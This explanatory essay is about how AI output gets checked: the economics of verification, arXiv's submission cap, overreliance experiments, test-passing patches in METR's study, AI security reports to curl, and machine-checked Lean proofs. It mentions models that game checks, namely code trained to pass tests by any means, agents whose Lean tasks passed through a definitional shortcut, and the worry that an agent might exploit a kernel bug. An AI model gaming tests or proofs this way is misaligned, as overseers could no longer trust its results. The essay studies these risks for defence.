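| Zone | Is it cheap to automate? | Is it affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing the line of code for reordering stock |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a ten-year plan for the hospital |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking sink |
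| Pure tacit | No | No | Rebuilding trust between two departments |

In the model, more computing power moves tasks from the bottom two rows of the table to the top two. Verification doesn't keep up because it relies on experience, which people gain by doing the work themselves. If AI does half of that work and nothing replaces the lost practice, the stock of experience eventually halves, and the cost to verify doubles at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as an early sign. When experts check AI output, their corrections become training data, which also speeds up automation.

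In the model, firms increasingly find it profitable to use AI output that nobody has verified, because they keep what they save on checking while customers and the public bear much of the risk. A firm that does check also develops tools and knowledge that its competitors can use without paying. If buyers can't tell checked from unchecked work, the cheaper unchecked work drives out the rest. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend stricter liability and compulsory insurance. In the example of the AI-written reports, making the firm bear 45% of the loss would be enough to make the check worth its cost to the firm.

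Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini calling the hidden risk "technical debt", a programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to repair later. *AI Debt* (2026) develops the same comparison and adds that the person who takes the shortcut is often not the one who has to repair it. Judges, teachers and reviewers have to check or correct what somebody else generated in a hurry.

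### Can human checking keep up?

The prediction depends most on the assumption that human verification can't grow as fast as AI output. This is partly a matter of definition, because the model counts a check as execution rather than verification once it is automated, as with software tests. Human verification then covers only what nobody has automated yet, so it looks slow no matter how many checks software takes over. The core model also takes wages and checking budgets as given. In practice, a shortage of verifiers would raise their pay, which would attract more people to the work and encourage firms to build better tools. Catalini and colleagues argue, however, that experience takes too long to build for this to close the gap.

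They also assume that an AI verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, so using one gives false confidence. They include this as a penalty, which they set to be large without measuring it. If the two systems make different mistakes, AI can take over much of the checking and the prediction weakens.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides human effort into specifying the task, checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the work into parts, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. In his simulations, a more capable AI cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but doubling the size of the task still doubled the effort. Liang acknowledges that this doubling follows from his assumptions. He also lists what would make those assumptions false, including automatic tests and formal proofs, which can make the effort of checking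 nearly independent of the task's size.

A cheap first look can also make scarce checks go further. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, considers somebody who can skim *K* records but verify only *B* of them, when a share *p* of the records would turn out to be informative. Choosing which ones to verify at random finds informative records at the rate *p*. Choosing after a skim raises the rate to at most about

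*p* + 0.59 √(*JK*/*B*)

where *J* measures, in bits, how much the skim reveals about whether a record is informative. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 records are informative and the verifier can check 100. Random checks would find one. A skim that reveals a thousandth of a bit per record, about 1% of what a perfect skim would reveal, could raise that to as many as 20.

Getting close to 20 requires the skim to score a few records much higher than the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, skimming more records adds very little. You's result also depends on nobody trying to fool the skim, which is a strong assumption when people can polish AI text with almost no effort. The result weakens the claim that human checking can't scale, but a user who relies on a skim still leaves 9,900 records unverified.

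### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, ran short of checking capacity in 2026. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these totals generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions to its category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years, as 闻乐 (2026) reports, while the total roughly doubled.

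Before AI, the time needed to write a paper limited how many most people could submit, and moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because reviewing them also takes moderators' time. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

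Despite the limit, submissions rose again to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have slowed the growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It applies to each person, so the total can still grow if more people submit. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit their papers.

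The limit doesn't depend on a paper's quality, so it delays good work along with bad. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on volunteers' time rather than on how much science people do. In terms of the decision rule, arXiv has many more papers to check but no more capacity to check them, and it has chosen to turn papers away.

arXiv has also shifted some of the checking to others. It lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks, as The Decoder explains, and now relies more on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers in computer science. Authors who submit unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), if there is unmistakable evidence such as references to papers that don't exist. The penalty raises the author's own loss from an undetected error. This is the more promising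 approach for errors of that kind, because authors can check their own references more cheaply than a moderator can. It does nothing about a paper whose references are real and whose conclusions are wrong.

### Do people check when it pays?

Experiments suggest that people weigh the effort of checking, but often skip checks that would take them very little effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that overreliance, meaning accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, is partly a choice people make by weighing effort against benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided, an explanation that made the advice quick to check reduced overreliance. In easy mazes, it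 made no difference. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as we would expect if people weigh effort against benefit.

An explanation has this effect only if it makes checking easier. A reader can trace a marked path through a maze and see at once whether it hits a wall, but a fluent paragraph can persuade them without giving them anything to test. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Similarly, in the comparison of checking aids in the first section, people who read AI-written explanations caught fewer errors.

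In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people across three experiments on questions whose answers take seconds to check. A well-known question of this type is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Many participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying for each correct answer and giving immediate feedback improved scores but didn't eliminate the effect.

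Experts can also be misled by wrong AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained none. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from lacking good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

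Participants in these experiments had little to lose. If a wrong answer costs someone a few cents of bonus, accepting the chatbot's answer can be reasonable even when checking it would take only ten seconds. Lawyers who file documents citing cases that don't exist are harder to explain, because a database search takes about a minute and a mistake can damage both the client and the firm. In 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained fabricated citations and other AI errors. According to Social Europe, the firm's review missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them.

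## What does running the code establish?

Checking a citation takes only a minute, but somebody has to decide to do it each time. Programmers can decide once for all their code, because software can run their tests automatically whenever someone changes it. Each test gives the program an input and compares the output with what the programmer expects. A large project may have thousands of tests, which a computer often runs in minutes.

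Suppose an AI model writes this function in the programming language Python to put a list of numbers in order:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return []
    first = numbers[0]
    smaller = [n for n in numbers if n < first]
    larger = [n for n in numbers if n > first]
    return sort(smaller) + [first] + sort(larger)
```

The function takes the first number, collects the smaller numbers and the larger ones, sorts each group in the same way and joins the results. A programmer tries three tests:

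| Input | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |
| `[5, 4, 3, 2, 1]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` |

All three pass. But `sort([40, 10, 40])` returns `[10, 40]`, because the function drops any later number that equals the first. If the pharmacist used it to find the median, or middle value, of three days' use, the answer would be 25 packs instead of 40.

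More tests help only if some of them use inputs that can expose the mistake. Suppose a function fails only on lists that contain a repeated number. If the tests use random lists of three whole numbers between 1 and a million, about three lists in a million contain a repeat, so a thousand tests have only a 0.3% chance of exposing the mistake. If they use lists of ten numbers between 1 and 20, about 93% contain a repeat, and the first test will probably fail.

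What the tests check also matters. A test can check one property of the output, such as whether the numbers are in increasing order, instead of comparing the whole output with a known answer. The faulty function always returns numbers in increasing order, so it would pass any number of these tests. Tests can reveal the mistake only if they also check that each number appears as often in the output as in the input.

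Together, those two properties are a specification of sorting, a precise statement of what the output must be. A test suite is a partial specification, because it covers only some inputs or some properties. Passing the tests is direct evidence about the inputs and properties they cover and indirect evidence about the rest. The indirect evidence is often good, since a function that sorts `[3, 1, 2]` will almost certainly sort `[6, 4, 5]`. It is weaker for unusual inputs, and for code from a model that has learned in training to pass tests by any available means.

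Tests can also be too strict. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. For example, a test that requires an exact error message will reject a correct program whose message is worded differently.

### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI model writes a patch (a set of code changes) for each problem, and an automated grader tests it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three such projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements.

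To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them into the projects' code. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model scored 50% if maintainers would have merged 34% of its patches. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

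Some of the patches the maintainers rejected were false accepts by the tests, because they didn't fix the original problem or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

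METR had made a smaller comparison in 2025, with one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. A gap is more surprising on the smaller changes, because there is less room for a patch to go wrong in ways that the tests don't cover.

The newest model in the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the share of rejected patches may be quite different for today's models. METR found weak evidence that the gap between maintainers' scores and test scores was growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but the difference fell to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that had been the best when they came out. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after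 a maintainer comments on it. METR expects better instructions to the models would fix many of the problems.

### What review costs in practice

In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers by 19%. This was surprising because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the slowdown is slightly less surprising because code that passes tests doesn't always satisfy maintainers.

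METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, gave unreliable results, mainly because some developers refused to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so METR (2026) thinks the experiment probably underestimates the speed-up. Some posts have reported that the follow-up found an 18% speed-up, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) says that METR made no such claim.

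Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure doesn't measure review alone, because it includes people telling the AI what to do as well as people correcting it.

### The curl project's security reports

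The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have seen the work of reviewing security reports change as AI improved. Phones, cars and televisions contain curl, so a security hole in it could affect billions of devices. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security holes. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

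Many of the false reports came from language models. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that named a function that didn't exist and described a crash and a debugging session that never happened. A reporter could produce such a report with almost no effort and might win a reward, while the maintainers sometimes spent a long time establishing that nothing in a report was true.

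Stenberg first tried to discourage such reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site about free software, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The number of reports fell, then rose again, but the new ones were much better. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, 15–16% of reports in the spring were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the false reports. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (daniel.haxx.se, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared. All of the hundreds of reports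 from the previous few months had involved AI, and they were typically accurate, although far too long.

Better reports take longer to process. According to Stenberg's talk, each one takes the maintainers hours or days, mostly to understand the problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability. They can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function by searching for the function's name, but they have to think carefully about a report of a real fault.

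A security report makes two claims: that the program misbehaves, and that an attacker could use this to do harm. AI has made the first claim much easier to check. Reports now often come with a reproducer, which is code or instructions that trigger the fault, so a maintainer can confirm the fault by running it. The reproducer is a certificate, meaning extra material supplied with an answer so that a verifier can confirm it with little work. It doesn't show whether an attacker could use the fault to do harm. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that many AI reports depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

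A batch of reports from November 2026 shows how different the two claims are. A scanner that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

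91% of the reports identified a real fault, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, partly because the project had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

AI tools have also found serious problems that curl's own checks had missed. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) describes one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time, which Luna Tong of Anthropic found with the scanner on 15 September. If a malicious server interrupted an upload in a particular way, curl would keep using memory it had already released. In rare conditions, the server could fill that memory with its own data and take control of the program. Tong supplied a complete setup for reproducing the attack, and the maintainers confirmed the report within hours. They brought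 the next release forward by two weeks to fix the vulnerability.

curl already had extensive tests, and other software had bombarded it with unusual inputs for years. An ordinary test of uploading a file would not reveal this flaw, because an ordinary server doesn't pause the upload, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer. For security, unlike for most everyday uses, it is little comfort that a program fails on only three inputs in a million, because an attacker will look for those three.

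A scan that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a program is secure. On 24 August Stenberg posted that two AI tools, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, could find no more vulnerabilities in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that a tool from the security company AISLE found six within days. The article appeared on AISLE's own site, so the comparison is partly advertising. But *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company's engineers and tools with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year. The serious flaw that Tong reported came to light three weeks after the Mythos and Codex Security scans found nothing.

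The maintainers want this information but can't keep up with it. They took all of July off from vulnerability reports and used some of the time to review other changes that had been waiting (Stenberg, 2026). For several days in October, about ten reports arrived each day. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*, adds that AI-assisted proposals for code changes were also rising steeply, and that some contributors didn't seem to understand what their AI had written. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. Since 26 October it has also handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more people can help. Handling them in public spreads the work without reducing it, and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these less serious flaws.

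Scanning can cost far less than this work. In an example Stenberg quotes from the company Contrast Security, an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming half an hour per finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A firm could start with the 1,000 findings that the scan marked as most severe, for about $36,000. If each finding took hours to days to review, as reports to curl do, the full review would cost far more than $128,000.

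### From tests to proof

Since tests can try only some inputs, programmers who need more certainty can prove that a program works on all of them. In February 2026 a general-purpose AI model did this for zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. It rewrote the library in Lean, ran the existing test suite successfully on the new version and then proved a theorem about it. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, gives the theorem, which in simpler notation is

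*decompress*(*compress*(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for every value of *level*, the setting that trades speed against size, and for all *data* shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte). Lean checked every step of the proof.

The theorem covers every input shorter than one gibibyte, including repeated values, empty files and combinations that no programmer would think of. The number of such inputs has about 2.6 billion digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. De Moura describes the proof as covering "every possible input", which is slightly too strong, because the theorem doesn't cover files of one gibibyte or more.

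The theorem also leaves out most other things that users want from zlib. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so it would still be true if *compress* and *decompress* both returned their input unchanged. It would also be true if compressing a photograph took a year, or if the two functions used a private format that no other program could read. The test suite can give evidence about some of these properties, but only for the inputs it contains.

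The theorem also omits damaged and malicious files, which is more serious. It applies only to data that the matching *compress* function produced, whereas a web browser has to decompress whatever an untrusted server sends. A file designed to crash the program could do so without contradicting the theorem. The proof also covers only the Lean version, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the original C version of zlib, which other programs already use.

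Further theorems could cover some of these gaps, but somebody would have to specify each property first. De Moura shows one way to make that easier: use a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. He wrote a three-line function that changes every item in a branching data structure, then asked an AI model for a version that handles the branches differently and a proof that the two always give the same result. The model wrote 70 lines of code and proof, but a reader who trusts Lean needs to understand only the three lines and the statement that the versions agree.

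The same approach would work for sorting. A programmer could specify the result with a slow method that repeatedly removes the smallest number from the list and adds it to the output. The faulty function at the start of this section disagrees with that method on `[40, 10, 40]`, so nobody could prove the two are equivalent. But the approach needs a simple program that is clearly right, and nobody can write one that computes whether code is secure or whether it does what the pharmacist had in mind. De Moura accepts that a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they meant.

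### Which properties are cheap to check

The cost of checking code therefore depends mainly on which property the user cares about:

| Property | How to check it | What makes it cheap or expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Output on given inputs | Run the code and compare | Very cheap once somebody knows the right answers |
| Output on all inputs | Prove that the code meets a specification | AI can write the proof, but a person has to check the specification |
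| Security | Search for attacks and assess what turns up | An attacker can use any input, and an unsuccessful search doesn't show that the code is secure |
| Maintainability | Ask an experienced maintainer to read the code | The real cost appears only when people change the code later |
| Fit to what the user wanted | Let the user try it | The user may not have said, or known, what they wanted |

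Programmers can automate part of a security check by using a language that prevents certain memory mistakes. The serious flaw in curl involved memory that the program had released, and Stenberg thinks such a language could probably have avoided it. He still rejects rewriting curl in one, because a rewrite would be slow and would introduce new problems. A safer language also wouldn't prevent other flaws, such as sending a password to the wrong server.

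Maintainability is harder to test because its true measure is how much trouble the code causes over the following years. A maintainer's opinion is a proxy for that, and the maintainers in METR's study disagreed with the projects' earlier decisions on about a third of the human patches. Automatic tools can check formatting and flag long functions, but they can't determine whether the next programmer will understand why the code works as it does.

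Whether a program does what the user wanted can be the hardest thing to check, even if the program is short. Suppose a pharmacist asks for a warning when stocks of amoxicillin run low, and the model writes code that counts expired packs as stock. The request didn't mention expiry dates, so the code could pass every test based on the request, and could even be proved to count every pack correctly. The pharmacist might discover the mistake only after finding a shelf full of expired packs, though one more test would then catch it every time.

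## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

The zlib theorem doesn't cover damaged files because nobody included them in its statement. Mathematicians now have the same problem on a larger scale. AI models write formal proofs of famous conjectures, and these proofs run to millions of lines. A computer can check every line within hours, but people still have to work out what statement the proof establishes.

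### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* gives a very small example, named `two_eq_two`, with the statement `2 = 2`. An author who hasn't written the proof yet can put `sorry` in its place. Lean then issues a warning and continues as if the proof were there, so people can build a long proof in pieces. The theorem counts as proved only when no `sorry` is left.

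People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are short commands such as "split this into two cases". Suppose the theorem is that if *a* ≤ *b*, *b* ≤ *c* and *c* ≤ *d*, then *a* ≤ *d*. The tactics might first combine *a* ≤ *b* with *b* ≤ *c* to get *a* ≤ *c*, then combine that with *c* ≤ *d*. Lean expands the tactics into a proof term, which gives every step and the rule that justifies it. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, the proof term is a program, and the statement is its type, meaning the kind of result it must produce. A proof of "if *A* then *B*" is a program that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*.

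The kernel then checks that the proof term has the right type. The kernel is small enough for people to audit, and mistakes elsewhere in Lean don't let a false theorem through, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof term, whether it came from a faulty tactic or an AI model. The proof term is therefore a certificate, like the two factors of RSA-896.

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects equal once an author defines them as equivalent, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can check whether an author has added a conjecture as a fourth axiom and then "proved" it in one line.

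### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote a guide to judging AI-generated Lean code in November 2026. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, he recommends asking four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

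Buzzard's example of a wrong statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. His version has *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean compiles it without an error.

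A false formal statement does little harm, because nobody can prove it and the failed attempts reveal the error. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose somebody writes that for all positive *a*, *b* and *c* there is some *n* ≥ 3 with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is true and takes two lines to prove. If *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, then *a* and *b* are both smaller than *c*, so *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ is smaller than *c* × (*a*³ + *b*³) = *c*⁴, and *n* = 4 works. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader could believe that it established Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

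Careful people make such mistakes too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites an example from Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Hales showed that the density inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where the constant *c* may differ between arrangements, but the intended statement needs one *c* for all of them. Giving AI models credit for any accepted proof rewards them for finding such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) reports that an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems with no content.

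A Lean expert can usually compare the formal and informal statements quickly, but some statements are very long. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't yet define everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One attempt to state it adds more than 10,000 lines. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the definitions behind its statement run to about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. If the code defined one group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition loose enough to include extra groups, because the theorem would still be provable.

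Compiling the code means running all of it through Lean, which builds the proof terms and passes them to the kernel. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until he could see it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He kept the code isolated from his files when he ran it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete them.

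Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove, for instance if a file redefines a familiar term. A program called Comparator guards against this. It takes a separate file that contains only the statement and the trusted library, and checks that the main code proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms.

### When the code covers less than the paper

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of the papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

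This fits the idea that Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence. If Lean code made no difference, three papers picked at random would all come from the 55% without it about one time in six. The true figure is probably higher, because papers that share a sign error aren't independent.

Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" on a list of papers could easily assume that it does.

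Other releases have similar gaps. Calderón's problem asks whether electrical measurements on an object's surface reveal how well each part of its inside conducts. OpenAI's Lean code shows that they don't always do so when conductivity varies very irregularly. The code doesn't cover the theorem that they do for certain smooth materials whose conductivity depends on direction. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) proves that theorem separately. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that a certain kind of four-dimensional space must be an ordinary sphere. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute it. The six accompanying papers go further and argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026)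 points out.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than eleven years.

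The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

for every complex number *s*. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians already understood. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

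The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers each of Buzzard's questions:

| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Used Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted | It matches |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
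| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib | An exact match |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Ran Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers | All accepted the proof |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the proof also came from Anthropic. This connection matters little here because other people can run the same programs on the same files and compare the results, though it would be a serious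 weakness in a review that depended on judgement.

The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. The program nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads, and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Alpöge's work with Claude had taken months.

Certification took only a day largely because the statement was already in the library. Nobody had to read thousands of lines of new definitions, and nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof, because the statement predated it. If Alpöge had proved the Hodge conjecture instead, the same programs would have run just as fast, but experts would first have had to work through the 10,000 lines of definitions.

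Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had the same advantage. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995, so nobody doubted the result, and the project was meant to check the argument by computer. Anthropic reports that Claude finished in 11 days, whereas mathematicians had expected it to take years. Wiles's paper was 129 pages long. The formal version has about 100,000 lines for each page, partly because Claude also had to prove earlier results that Wiles could cite.

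Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, which the tool Comparator confirmed matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. AI agents wrote the statements of the other theorems, about 29,500 in all. An odd definition in one of those can't undermine the result, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Lean's kernel guarantees that the intermediate steps prove it, whatever those steps mean.

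Writing a formal proof can take a great deal of computation. Claude generated about six billion tokens for the Fermat project, to check a proof that already existed. But each reader of an ordinary paper has to check it again, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can use the same formal proof to check the result. Machine checking is also more thorough than human reading. Several mathematicians spent two months on Wiles's first version in 1993 before one of them asked about a step that turned out to have a gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

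### Bugs in the kernel

If a fault in the kernel lets through a proof of one false statement, such as 0 = 1, an author can use that statement to prove anything. Such faults used to be very rare. In 2026, as AI models became good at finding bugs, people discovered several within a short time, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) raises the further worry that an AI agent told to prove something might find it easier to exploit a bug than to find a valid proof. He has not seen an agent do this without being asked.

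The usual defence is to export the proof and run it through several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. To be accepted, a false proof would then have to trigger a bug in every checker. A public collection now has 36 such checkers. Using an exported file also protects the checkers from any malicious code in the original.

If Lean's rules allowed a contradiction, though, every checker that followed them correctly would have the same flaw. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

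After all these checks, a kernel bug is about the least likely reason for the Riemann proof to be wrong. Most AI-generated Lean code has been through fewer checkers, but even there a misleading theorem statement is much more likely than a kernel bug.

### Validity, fidelity and significance

Kallel and El Louadi divide the verification of a mathematical result into three layers:

| Layer | What it settles | Who or what checks it | Cost as the number of results grows |
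|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the proof follows from the axioms | The kernel | Falls towards zero |
| Fidelity of the statement | Whether the formal statement means what people mean by the informal one | An expert in both the subject and Lean | Roughly constant per result |
| Significance | Whether the result is new and important | The mathematical community | Rises |

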